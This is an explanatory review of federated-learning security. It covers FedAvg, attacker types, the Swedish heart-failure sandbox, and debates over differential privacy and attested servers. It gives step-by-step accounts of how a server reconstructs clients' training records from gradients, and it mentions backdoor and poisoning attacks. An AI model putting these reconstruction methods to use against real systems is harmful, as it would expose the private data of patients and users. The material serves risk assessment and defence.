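# Security of federated learning: leaked training data, corrupted and copied models, and why defences need updating

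## How federated learning works and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the phones, hospitals or companies that hold it. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinating server, which combines them and sends out an improved model. The cycle then repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term at Google with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to copy to a data centre. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, describes a similar problem in medicine, where the total number of patients may be large but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot easily pool them.

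Federated learning is meant to protect privacy by sending the server only what it needs to improve the model. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update (whatever a participant sends back) can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. That is correct, but an update could still, in principle, contain as much information as the whole dataset. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey by researchers from some two dozen institutions, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) make the same argument but concede that the basic method carries no formal guarantee of privacy. Someone who knows the previous model and one participant's update can sometimes infer a training example. Because the server never sees the data, it also has little evidence to judge whether an update came from honest training.

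### Models, losses, gradients and steps

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A very small one might predict a taxi fare as w times the distance, where w is its only weight. A neural network is the same kind of formula with far more weights, and the next-word predictor that McMahan and colleagues trained had about five million.

The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Suppose a 1 km trip cost 3 euros and the weight w is currently 1. The model predicts 1 euro, so the squared-error loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all examples small.

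The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, so it has one entry per weight. For the taxi model, with distance x and fare y, it equals 2x(wx − y), which here is −4. The minus sign means raising w would lower the loss. The expression contains both x and y, the private facts about the trip, which is the basic reason a gradient can leak data.

A training step moves the weights slightly against the gradient, from w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. With η = 0.25, the taxi model goes from w = 1 to w = 2, and the loss on that trip drops from 4 to 1. Real training usually averages the gradient over a small batch of examples before each step and takes many steps.

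### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues named their training method Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. It and its variants remain among the most popular algorithms in deployed systems, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review by a team at Google. The participants are called clients.

1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
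2. The selected clients download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each client runs that program on its own examples and ends up with its own, slightly different weights.
4. The clients send their results back, and the server averages them, giving more influence to clients with more examples. It may drop stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round begins.

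Write w_t for the shared weights at the start of round t, n_k for the number of examples on client k, n for the total over all K clients, and w^k_{t+1} for the weights client k has after local training. The averaging rule is then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

For example, three taxi firms hold 10, 30 and 60 trips. All three start from w = 1, and after local training they have 4, 3 and 2. The server multiplies each firm's weight by its share of the trips and adds the results to get the new shared weight, 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.5. A plain average would have given 3, so the result is closer to the largest firm's weight. The firms could equally send the changes in their weights, +3, +2 and +1. The weighted average of these changes is 1.5, which the server adds to the old value of 1 to get the same 2.5. For a network with five million weights, the server does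 this calculation once per weight.

The fractions in the formula add up to 1 only if every client reports. If the largest firm drops out, the server has to divide by the remaining 40 trips, which gives 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25. Dividing by the old total of 100 would give 1.3, which is lower than either remaining firm's answer.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of neural networks works by training pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate small samples. The averaged network was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original network. This is why the server begins every round by sending the same current model to all the clients that will train. Those clients therefore get a copy of the model without having to steal it.

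### One gradient or many steps

Clients can do very different amounts of work before they report. In the simplest version, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient over all its local data and sends that. The server averages the gradients and takes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here g_k is client k's gradient at the shared weights w_t. The result is the same if each client takes the step itself and the server averages the resulting weights, so FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg with one local step. In ordinary FedAvg, each client takes many steps. A client with 600 examples that uses batches of 10 and goes through its data five times takes 300 steps before it sends anything.

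Clients take many local steps between rounds to reduce communication, which matters when an operator has to wait for phones to be on a charger. On a handwritten-digit task with the data shuffled and split evenly over 100 clients, FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while FedAvg with 300 local steps needed 20. The gain was smaller when most clients held only two of the ten digits, with the count falling from 483 rounds to 229. It was large again on a more realistic task, next-word prediction from the public posts of over 500,000 social-network users, where the count fell from 820 rounds to 35.

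The number of steps also changes what the server can work out from an update. In the example with a single taxi trip, the client reports w = 2 after one step. The server has the starting weight, 1, and η, 0.25, so it can recover the gradient, −4, exactly. If the client takes three steps, its weight goes from 1 to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, and the server can calculate only the total change of 1.75. That total mixes three gradients (−4, −2 and −1), and the client computed the last two at weights it never sent. With one weight, one example and a known number of steps, anybody could still work backwards. With millions of weights and hundreds of steps over shuffled batches, there is much more to guess.

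McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that if a model's inputs record which words occur in a text, and the update is a single total gradient, its non-zero entries show which words the user typed. They thought the sum of many gradients from a dense network would be harder to attack, though attacks were still possible. A successful attack on a single gradient is therefore evidence about FedSGD, and whether it also works against FedAvg has to be tested separately.

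### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues divide federations into cross-device federations, made up of very many phones or similar devices, and cross-silo federations, made up of a few organisations, typically 2 to 100. Their order-of-magnitude figures for the cross-device kind, from around 2019 to 2021, are a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once in a training task, the server does not address it by name, and at least 5% of the phones in a round can be expected to drop out. Organisations in a cross-silo federation can be addressed by name, are almost always available, and can take part in every round and keep information from one round to the next.

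Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the standard example of cross-device federated learning. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had trained and launched more than thirty Gboard language models using federated learning with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output. They also mention production systems at Apple and Meta. The models are small by current standards. At the time of the report, federated systems could reliably train models with millions of parameters, and the main obstacle to training larger ones was phones' limited memory and processing power.

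A current cross-silo case comes from drug discovery. Apheris, a company that runs federated networks, brought together AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda to continue training OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules bound to them. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, the five companies used 20,167 confidential structures, trained inside their own infrastructure and exchanged only parameter updates. Apheris' *Federated Learning* reports that each partner contributed several thousand structures and that the work took under ten weeks. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*, the press release for a follow-on project, reports that the share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52%, better than any version that a single partner had tuned on its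 own data. These figures come from the operator, and Inc. Russia notes that the work has not been peer reviewed and that independent researchers cannot freely test the model. In the follow-on project, with training due to start in September 2026, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson will each receive the finished model to run themselves.

The averaging formula shows why the size of the federation matters for security. If a thousand phones hold equal amounts of data, each has a thousandth of the influence on a round, whereas each of five equal companies has a fifth, and has it in every round. Avent and colleagues similarly write that an attacker who controls one client may be insignificant in a cross-device federation but could have an enormous impact in a cross-silo one. On the other hand, nobody vets the owners of a hundred million phones, while a drug company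 knows its four partners and has contracts with them.

### Attackers by position

**The server** receives the updates. Without further protection, whoever runs it can inspect each one individually, in every round. Avent and colleagues define this attacker as anyone with root access (full administrative control), whether by design or by breaking in. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a network in which hospitals send their locally trained parameters to a cloud owned by T-Systems, where Apheris combines them. Depending on who administers the machines, staff at either company might be able to inspect the parameters.

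**A client** receives the shared model, including its weights, in each round it joins. It controls its data, its training and what it sends back. A phone that takes part once sees one intermediate version that is soon out of date, while a hospital or drug company may see every version. Clients can also collude with each other or with the server, so an analysis that assumes each attacker acts alone may underestimate the risk.

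**An outsider** takes no part in training and has access only to the finished model, usually by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Security researchers call this black-box access, and they call access to the model's weights white-box access. Avent and colleagues observe that when a model is deployed on phones, a partly compromised phone gives black-box access to it and a fully compromised one gives white-box access. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also counts anyone who intercepts traffic between clients and server as an outsider. Engineers and analysts inside the operating organisation are harder to classify, since they may see several trained versions of a model without controlling the server.

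### Attackers by conduct

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. Daly and colleagues describe a server of this kind, where the attacker can store and analyse everything that arrives but cannot deploy new code. A malicious party can break the protocol, so a malicious client can send any numbers it likes in place of a real update, and a malicious server can alter the model it sends out or the way the rounds run.

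A defence may hold against an attacker who follows the training protocol but fail against one who breaks it, so a claim of protection means little unless the assumed behaviour is stated. For instance, secure aggregation uses cryptography so that the server sees only the sum of the updates. The guarantee Daly and colleagues give for the single-server version assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. The distinction fits poorly for an outsider who only queries the finished model, because they take no part in the training protocol.

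### Classes of attack

An honest-but-curious party can read data out of updates or models passively, without leaving a trace in the training. Corrupting the model requires someone to act maliciously. In the table, "integrity" means the correctness of the model and its answers.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What is under attack | Who can mount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Recovers training examples from an update (gradient inversion) or from a model | Confidentiality of data | The server, from updates; clients, from the shared models they receive; outsiders, from the finished model |
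| Membership inference | Decides whether a given record or person was in the training data | Confidentiality of data | The server, clients and outsiders |
| Poisoning | Sends corrupted data or updates to damage or steer the model | Integrity | Malicious clients; a malicious server; anyone able to tamper with a client's training data |
| Backdoors | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs of the attacker's choosing | Integrity | The same parties as for poisoning |
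| Evasion | Alters an input to the finished model so that it gives a wrong answer | Integrity | Anyone who can submit inputs; access to the weights helps |
| Model extraction | Copies the model's weights or behaviour by querying it | Confidentiality of the model | Outsiders with query access; clients that already hold the weights have no need of it |

Sources differ on whether the server belongs in the poisoning and backdoor rows. In their overview of attack classes, Raj P V and colleagues attribute attacks on the model's performance to participants alone, but elsewhere in the survey they say the server can manipulate the shared model directly. Avent and colleagues state that an attacker who compromises the server can easily carry out both kinds of attack. Their view follows from how a round works, since the server writes the new model. Research on poisoning still mostly concerns clients,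 perhaps because the operator usually wants a working model.

Backdoors and evasion are easy to confuse because both end with a wrong answer on a particular input. An attacker plants a backdoor during training, whereas evasion needs no access to training and works even on a model that everyone trained honestly. An attacker can also combine the two. Avent and colleagues describe one who trains an image classifier to associate a small visual mark with the label "bird", then adds that mark to a photograph of a green car so that the classifier labels the car a bird.

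Defences against different threats in the table can conflict. A server that inspects individual updates may notice a poisoned one, but it can also use those updates to try to reconstruct clients' training data. Hiding individual updates with cryptography makes that data safer from the server, but it also hides a malicious client's update.

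## Four views on what makes federated learning secure

People who build, attack and regulate federated systems disagree about what would make one secure. Some think that keeping data local removes most of the risk, and that operators should measure what remains under realistic conditions. Others would treat every update as sensitive data unless a mathematical guarantee limits what it can reveal. A third group wants the server to prove which program it runs, and a fourth expects any fixed defence to fail eventually and so treats security as ongoing maintenance. The disagreement mattered in practice in Sweden, where a privacy authority had to decide how to classify, in law, the exchange of model weights between two healthcare providers.

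### The Swedish heart-failure project

Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted a model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The model needed to learn from both providers' patient data to perform well enough. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. In autumn 2022, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) made it the subject of its first regulatory sandbox, a series of workshops in which the authority advises on how the law applies to a planned system.

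According to IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), two healthcare providers would each train a model on variables such as sex, age and length of stay, and a central server would combine the two sets of weights. The finished model would estimate each patient's probability of readmission as a number between 0 and 1. The providers used no real patient data during the project.

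IMY first considered whether each provider could train on its own patients' records and thought it probably could. Swedish law lets healthcare providers use patient data to improve the quality of care, and IMY read that purpose as covering new technology.

It then asked whether the providers would be disclosing patient data to each other, which they had chosen federated learning to avoid. The providers themselves had told IMY that a local model might "remember" its training data and that the weights could then carry those data to the server. IMY described two ways in which one provider might use the shared model to get at the other's patients:

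- **Membership inference.** The attacker feeds the shared model its own patients' records along with invented ones, and trains a second model to tell from the answers which records were in the training data. It then tries similar records, keeps the ones that look like training data and strikes out its own patients. The rest probably belong to the other provider. The method needs two patient groups that are fairly alike.
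- **Model inversion.** The attacker starts with a random record and changes its values step by step until the predicted probability of readmission comes close to 1. IMY took such a record to be a likely member of the training data. That inference looks weak, since a model that has learned a general pattern will also give a high probability to a very ill patient it has never seen.

The providers estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might then succeed. IMY gave no measured success rate. Its *English Summary* describes extraction as "possible, albeit cumbersome", and IMY considered this enough to conclude that the providers would be disclosing personal data to each other. It added that this might not hold for other forms of federated learning.

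With only two participants, each can also work out the other's weights more directly, which IMY did not discuss. If the server takes a weighted average, each provider can subtract its own contribution from the average to find what the other sent. For the two taxi firms with 10 and 30 trips, the average weight was 3.25. The smaller firm sent 4 and has a quarter of the trips, so it can calculate that the larger firm sent (3.25 − 0.25 × 4) / 0.75 = 3. Each hospital could therefore see as much of the other's updates as the server does, even if cryptography hid everything except the sum.

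The last question was whether the law allowed such a disclosure. Both providers are public authorities and can request information from each other, but patient data are generally secret. IMY did not examine whether any exception applied, and nobody had identified a legal basis for the disclosure.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, write that the project was not extended as a result. IMY's report contains nothing about the project ending, and the participants told IMY that the guidance would help their further work. Valadi and colleagues also present IMY's concern as gradient inversion (reconstructing training examples from an update), whereas IMY named membership inference and model inversion by the other provider. They describe a useful project lost to an uncertain risk, but six of the seven authors have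 a stake in the technology, since five work for Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning company, and one works at AI Sweden. Related work continued in LeakPro, a project that AI Sweden describes as a successor to the sandbox. LeakPro's public code repository now holds the attacks that Valadi and colleagues used.

IMY has since become more encouraging. In its report to the government, *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025), IMY listed federated analysis among the privacy-enhancing technologies, recommended more public funding for research on them, and called for clearer guidance because legal uncertainty holds back innovation. By spring 2026 it had run another sandbox, on trusted execution environments (TEEs) in connected vehicles. A TEE is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter the code it runs. IMY (2026) said that April that TEEs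 can make data processing safer than traditional cloud services do.

This is a change of emphasis rather than a reversal, because the 2023 finding covered one configuration and IMY had already suggested improving it with differential privacy and limits on the model's complexity. Valadi and colleagues cite a government inquiry, Regeringen's *SOU 2026:44* (2026), for the shift in Swedish policy. The inquiry classes federated learning as a way to minimise data and lists differential privacy separately, under techniques for removing identities.

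### Keep the data local and measure what remains

The first argument for this view is that a server that receives only updates gives an attacker much less to steal than a pooled database would. Without federated learning, the hospitals could either copy all their records to one place, where a single break-in would expose everything, or give up the joint model and accept worse predictions.

RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), a commentary by Vanessa Geidel, applies this reasoning to states. Australia and its neighbours face cyberattacks, disinformation and maritime threats that cross borders, but countries often restrict the export of raw data. Geidel proposes that they train shared detection models while each keeps its own records. She cites Fubon, a Taiwanese financial group, whose federated fraud model had an 80% success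 rate and stopped NT$360 million from reaching criminals.

The Fubon figures are evidence that federated learning can be useful, but they don't measure how much the updates leaked. Geidel also overstates the protection when she writes that federated learning "anonymizes data", since the basic method doesn't formally guarantee privacy.

Valadi and colleagues accept that updates can leak training data, but point out that many published attacks relied on simplified networks or idealised training. An operator or regulator who assumes those attacks would work in practice may abandon a valuable system, but dismissing them may expose patients' data. The researchers want people to assess each system's risk with the model and training procedure it will actually use. In their tests, attacks failed to reconstruct training images from most of the modern image models.

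They tested image models and leave open whether the findings apply to other data, such as the tables of patient variables in the Swedish project. They also warn that common set-ups in medical imaging resemble some of the configurations they found vulnerable.

### Treat an update as sensitive until a guarantee says otherwise

Researchers who publish reconstruction attacks, and those who work on differential privacy, hold that a failed attack shows only that one attacker failed. For example, Valadi and colleagues' own attack on one object detector produced a blank image at ordinary numerical precision but recovered faint structure at higher precision. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt would have called the model safe, even though the attack had failed only because of rounding error.

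An attacker can also wait. A server can store updates and try again in ten years with better methods, and a patient cannot change a leaked medical history like a password. Holders of this view therefore want a limit on leakage that covers every attack, including ones not yet invented. Differential privacy provides such a limit by adding random noise. Until one is in place, they would handle updates as carefully as the records used to compute them.

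IMY reasoned similarly. It treated exchanging weights as a disclosure because data could be extracted from them, without first asking how likely that was.

The main objection is that noise makes a model less accurate, and too little of it gives no useful guarantee. The 2024 review by Daly and colleagues gives an example from Google. Phones training a text-selection feature for Android added noise to their updates, but too little for a meaningful formal guarantee, so Google had to rely instead on tests of what the model had memorised.

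### Make the server prove what it runs

A client in an ordinary federation has to trust the server. The operator may promise to combine updates immediately, add noise and delete the originals, but a phone's owner cannot check. An expert could, with effort, inspect the program on the phone, but not the one in the data centre.

Researchers at Google responded by changing the definition of federated learning. The one they had helped to write in 2019 required raw data to stay with the client, which would send only narrowly focused updates meant for immediate aggregation. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed that a complete system should give clients control over their data, which programs may use them, and how well those programs anonymise the results. The new definition does not specify where the data are, and instead uses four privacy principles from earlier work at Google. The table summarises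 how Daly and colleagues judged past systems against each principle.

| Principle | Systems of 2017–2020 | Systems of 2021–2024 | Goal from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation: each party sees as little as possible | Raw data stay on the device; the server combines updates at once | Cryptography or trusted aggregators can hide individual updates from the operator | Data may sit on the device or in the cloud, but only approved programs can open them, and access can end at once |
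| Data anonymisation: results reveal nothing unique to one person | No formal guarantee | Differential privacy, though the more accurate version requires trust in the server | The same accuracy, with strong protection even from a malicious operator |
| Transparency and control | Users choose whether to take part | Users can also read the source code of some systems | Users see the purpose of each computation and choose which to allow |
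| Verifiability | Outsiders can inspect open code, but checking what a device runs is difficult | No change | Devices and servers check each other's code, and clients can check the privacy protections |

According to the same paper, the term "federated learning" has never been enough to describe a system's privacy. Two systems can both keep raw data on phones, but one operator may read every update while the other sees only a noisy total.

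*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google built on these principles and now uses for its Gboard keyboard. Phones upload their training examples in encrypted form, and only programs that are listed in a public log and run inside TEEs can obtain the keys. In a process called remote attestation, the processor supplies a signed statement of which program it is running.

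This is arguably no longer federated learning under the 2019 definition, because the raw data leave the phone. Google argues that users gain more from knowing what can happen to their data than from knowing where the data are. All the authors work for Google, so the published code matters more than their assurances. They also acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations.

### Treat security as maintenance

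Researchers who break published defences tend to doubt that any of these protections will last on its own. Designers test a defence against the attacks they know about, but attackers can read the design before choosing a method. Security agencies likewise recommend monitoring and patching AI systems, as they do for other software.

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, is one example. It seemed to hinder reconstruction because the server doesn't know which parts were off. Valadi and colleagues cite later work by Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, who showed that an attacker can infer which parts were off when the update comes from a very small batch.

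Changes to a system can also affect its security, even if the attacks stay the same. Valadi and colleagues found that reordering a few operations inside one image network determined whether their attack worked. If that is typical, a safety assessment applies to only one version of a model, and an operator who changes the architecture or training procedure needs a new one. IMY's finding was equally limited in scope.

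A patch protects the next round of training, but it cannot recall a model update that somebody has already copied. Treating security as maintenance also gives little help to a regulator who has to approve or refuse a system today, unless it comes with a standard for what is good enough at the start.

### Where the views combine and where they conflict

These views are largely compatible. Google's new system uses differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what the results reveal, and attestation to show that the server really adds it. Its operators could also run attacks against their own models and replace components as weaknesses appear. A group of hospitals could do the same while each keeps its records on site.

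The Swedish case shows why one measure may not replace another. An attested server would not have removed IMY's objection, because the suspected attacker was the other provider, which was entitled to the finished model. Differential privacy would have addressed that risk directly but made the model less accurate. The providers could have measured how likely the attacks were to succeed, but this would have settled the legal question only if IMY had accepted a low probability as good enough.

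Some of these views also conflict. Keeping data local and uploading them to attested hardware rely on different protections. If the hardware's security fails, an attacker may get the training examples themselves, whereas a break-in at an older server would have exposed model updates. Formal guarantees and maintenance also reflect different assumptions about what becomes less secure over time. A proof about differential privacy remains valid, but the code that implements it can contain errors that someone has to fix.

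Verification can make repairs harder. In the 2026 paper, Daly and colleagues explain that each upload is tied to exact versions of the programs allowed to process it. A corrected version would not be allowed to process data that phones had already sent, so the operator would have to collect new uploads or keep using the old program.

None of the four views covers dishonest clients in much detail. A server can prove that it averaged the updates correctly and still produce a corrupted model, because attesting the server's code does not verify the clients' data.

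The disagreements come down to these questions:

1. Can a server rebuild training data from the updates of a realistic system, and how much does a failed attempt prove?
2. If cryptography hides individual updates, does that stop a server that breaks the rules?
3. What does the finished model reveal about the people in its training data, and what does differential privacy guarantee at an accuracy that operators can accept?
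4. Can a few dishonest participants spoil the model under realistic conditions?
5. Can an operator keep out a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance untouched?
6. Can a system hide updates from the server and still check them for corruption, and does attested hardware make that possible?
7. What can participants do with the copy of the model that each of them holds?
8. How long have published defences survived once researchers designed attacks specifically against them?
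9. How should operators patch and repair a deployed system, and what should regulators require of them?

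## Can training data be rebuilt from an update?

A server that follows the protocol can sometimes rebuild training records exactly from an update. For some networks the calculation is little more than a division, but for others the best published methods produce only noise.

The taxi model illustrates the difference. At w = 1, its gradient was −4 for a 1 km trip that cost 3 euros. A 2 km trip for 3 euros also gives −4, so a server that sees only this number cannot tell the two trips apart. Suppose the model also has a bias, a constant b that it adds to its prediction, which starts at 0. The gradient for b is 2(wx + b − y), which is the gradient for w without the factor x. The 1 km trip gives −4 for both gradients, while the 2 km trip gives −4 for w and −2 for b. The server can divide the gradient for w by the gradient for b to get the distance, then use either gradient to calculate the fare.

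### Exact recovery from a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every entry of the input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a bias. For an input x, a neuron with weights w and bias b computes z = w·x + b. Let e, the neuron's error, be the rate at which the loss changes as z changes. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = e\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

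as long as e is not zero. Suppose record A is (2, −1, 3) and the error is 0.5. The weight gradient is (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing one by the other returns (2, −1, 3), and the server doesn't have to guess anything.

Clients usually train on several records at once, and the records' gradients add up. Let record B be (0, 1, 1), also with an error of 0.5. It adds (0, 0.5, 0.5) to the weight gradient and 0.5 to the bias gradient, which makes the totals (1, 0, 2) and 1. The ratio is now (1, 0, 2), which is halfway between A and B and matches neither. Averaging over the batch halves both totals, so the ratio stays the same. If the errors have opposite signs, the ratio can lie far from both records. For example, errors of 0.5 for A and −0.25 for B give a ratio of (4, −3, 5).

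Many networks follow the layer with a ReLU, a function that outputs zero whenever z is negative. If a record makes a neuron's z negative, it adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch makes z positive, that neuron's ratio equals that record exactly. A layer with 1,000 neurons gives the server 1,000 ratios, and some of them may each equal a single record.

### Subtracting one record to expose the next

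A neuron's weights and bias define a flat boundary in the space of possible inputs, and the neuron switches on only for records on one side of it. Such a boundary can separate a single record from the rest of the batch if that record is at the edge, but not if the other records surround it. This limited how many records an attack could recover by isolating them. Even an attack by Boenisch and colleagues in which the server altered the weights recovered only about half of a batch of 100 records with 1,000 neurons.

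Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get past this limit by subtracting each record they recover. Suppose one neuron switches on for both A and B, and another only for A. The second neuron reveals A. The server has a copy of the model, so it can calculate that A contributed (1, −0.5, 1.5) and 0.5 to the first neuron's totals of (1, 0, 2) and 1. Subtracting A's contribution leaves (0, 0.5, 0.5) and 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives B. In a larger batch, removing B may isolate another record, and so on. The method resembles the decoding of Luby transform codes, which protect data against losses in transmission. The receiver of such a code also looks for a piece with one unknown, solves it and cancels it from the other pieces.

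The server also needs A's label to calculate A's contribution. It tries every possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. No label does this for a blend, so the same test detects blends. The server has to catch them because subtracting a false record would corrupt everything it recovered afterwards.

The table gives the average percentage of a batch that this procedure recovered when the server did not tamper with the model.

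| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 100 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 72.2 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| HARUS (tables of phone-sensor readings) | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
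| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi summarise this as 94–100% recovery on image benchmarks at batch sizes of up to 128. At a batch size of 128, recovery is that high on only two of the seven image datasets.

The attack also works only under narrow conditions. The network must begin with a fully connected layer and a ReLU, whereas most image networks begin with a convolution, which applies the same small filter across the picture. The client must send the gradient of a single batch, and the server must see it separately from other clients' gradients. The experiments used a two-layer network with random starting weights, so they represent the first round of training better than later ones. The researchers leave convolutional layers and FedAvg to future work.

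Unusual records are the easiest to recover. In one batch of 256, the procedure recovered 61 records over five passes (17, 18, 13, 10 and 3) before it stalled, and most of them were atypical. In a separate batch of ImageNet pictures, the most exposed were visibly darker than the rest. If medical data behave similarly, the most exposed patients would be those with rare combinations of values, who may also be the easiest to identify.

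### Checking a reconstruction without the original

It is much harder to judge whether a reconstruction is plausible when it is a row of numbers, such as the patient variables in the Swedish heart-failure project, than when it is a photograph, because a blend of two patients can look like a third patient. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such tables that includes a way to certify the results. In this attack, the server breaks the protocol by altering the weights it sends out over several rounds.

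The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. The neurons' boundaries are then parallel and cut the space of possible records into slices. After rescaling, the server subtracts one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's, which leaves the total for the records in the slice between them. A total of zero means the slice is empty.

To find out whether a slice holds one record or several, the server measures it again in the next round with new random weights in the last layer. This changes every record's error. If the slice holds only A, its total changes only in length, for example from (1, −0.5, 1.5) to (0.4, −0.2, 0.6). If it holds A and B, their errors change by different factors, so the total points in a new direction. The server also divides each slice into smaller ones between rounds and checks whether the old total is a weighted sum of the new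 totals. Diana and colleagues prove that if it is, each new slice almost certainly holds at most one record, provided that no record in the old slice is a weighted sum of the others.

In a test with 2,048 Californian census records, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and verified them all by round 12. It also recovered each person's income, which the model was learning to predict. An earlier attack by the same group needed 20 rounds under its best settings. After four rounds, that earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

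SPEAR, a 2024 attack by Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, can also check its results, and a server can run it while following the protocol. A layer's weight gradient is a sum of one term per record, each an error multiplied by an input. The matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it contains, therefore cannot exceed the number of records. Such a matrix can be split into terms in infinitely many ways, but the zeros left by switched-off neurons identify the right one. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, SPEAR recovered ImageNet-sized inputs in batches of up to about 25. Its successor, SPEAR++, reached about 65 with 1,000 neurons but failed at 150. Diana and colleagues say this line of work has handled batches of up to 200, but that a batch must contain fewer records than each record has values. Photographs easily satisfy this, but for a table with 18 columns, the attack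 would work only on batches of up to 17 rows.

### Guessing images by matching gradients

Many networks offer no such shortcut, so attackers guess instead. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the standard method, gradient matching, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, in 2019. The server starts with an image of random noise, calculates the gradient that this image would have produced, and compares it with the one the client sent. It then changes the pixels slightly to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this thousands of times. If g is the client's gradient and d measures the distance between two gradients, the server looks for

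$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x, y),\; g\big)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and y for the label. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this on small, simple networks. In 2020, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues extended it to larger images and to ResNets, a widely used family of deep image networks. They compared the direction of the gradients rather than their full difference, and added a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search towards images that look natural.

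A reconstructed image can match the gradient perfectly and still be wrong. The two taxi trips had the same gradient, so no search could have shown which one took place. A large network provides millions of gradient entries instead of one, but many images may still match them about equally well.

### Gradient matching on current image models

By 2025, several groups had re-examined the early demonstrations. Guo, Wang and colleagues tested the main types of attack in experiments that year, and other teams reviewed the literature. They concluded, as did Valadi and colleagues, that realistic settings limit the attacks much more than the first results suggested.

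Valadi and colleagues report mostly failures, so they had to show that their attack was strong, and they began by improving the method. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer by the mean and variance of the current batch. Clients often send the server a running average of these statistics, made up of 90% of the old average and 10% of the current batch's value. Earlier attacks used this average directly, but the server can calculate the batch's value exactly because it sent out the old average. If the average mean rises from 2 to 2.3, the mean for the client's batch was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2 = 5.

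With this extra information, the attack recovered recognisable content from batches of 16 small photographs on a ResNet that normalises before each convolution. It failed on an otherwise similar ResNet that normalises afterwards, but worked on that network too when clients normalised with fixed averages instead of the current batch's statistics (inference mode).

The researchers also designed a probe to show why an attack fails. The probe moves in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each step, it checks whether a move towards the true image improves the gradient match more than any of ten random moves of the same length. If random moves often do better, matching gradients gives an attacker who starts from noise little guidance towards the image. The probe needs the true image, so it is useful to operators testing their systems but not to attackers. It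 takes far less computation than a full attack.

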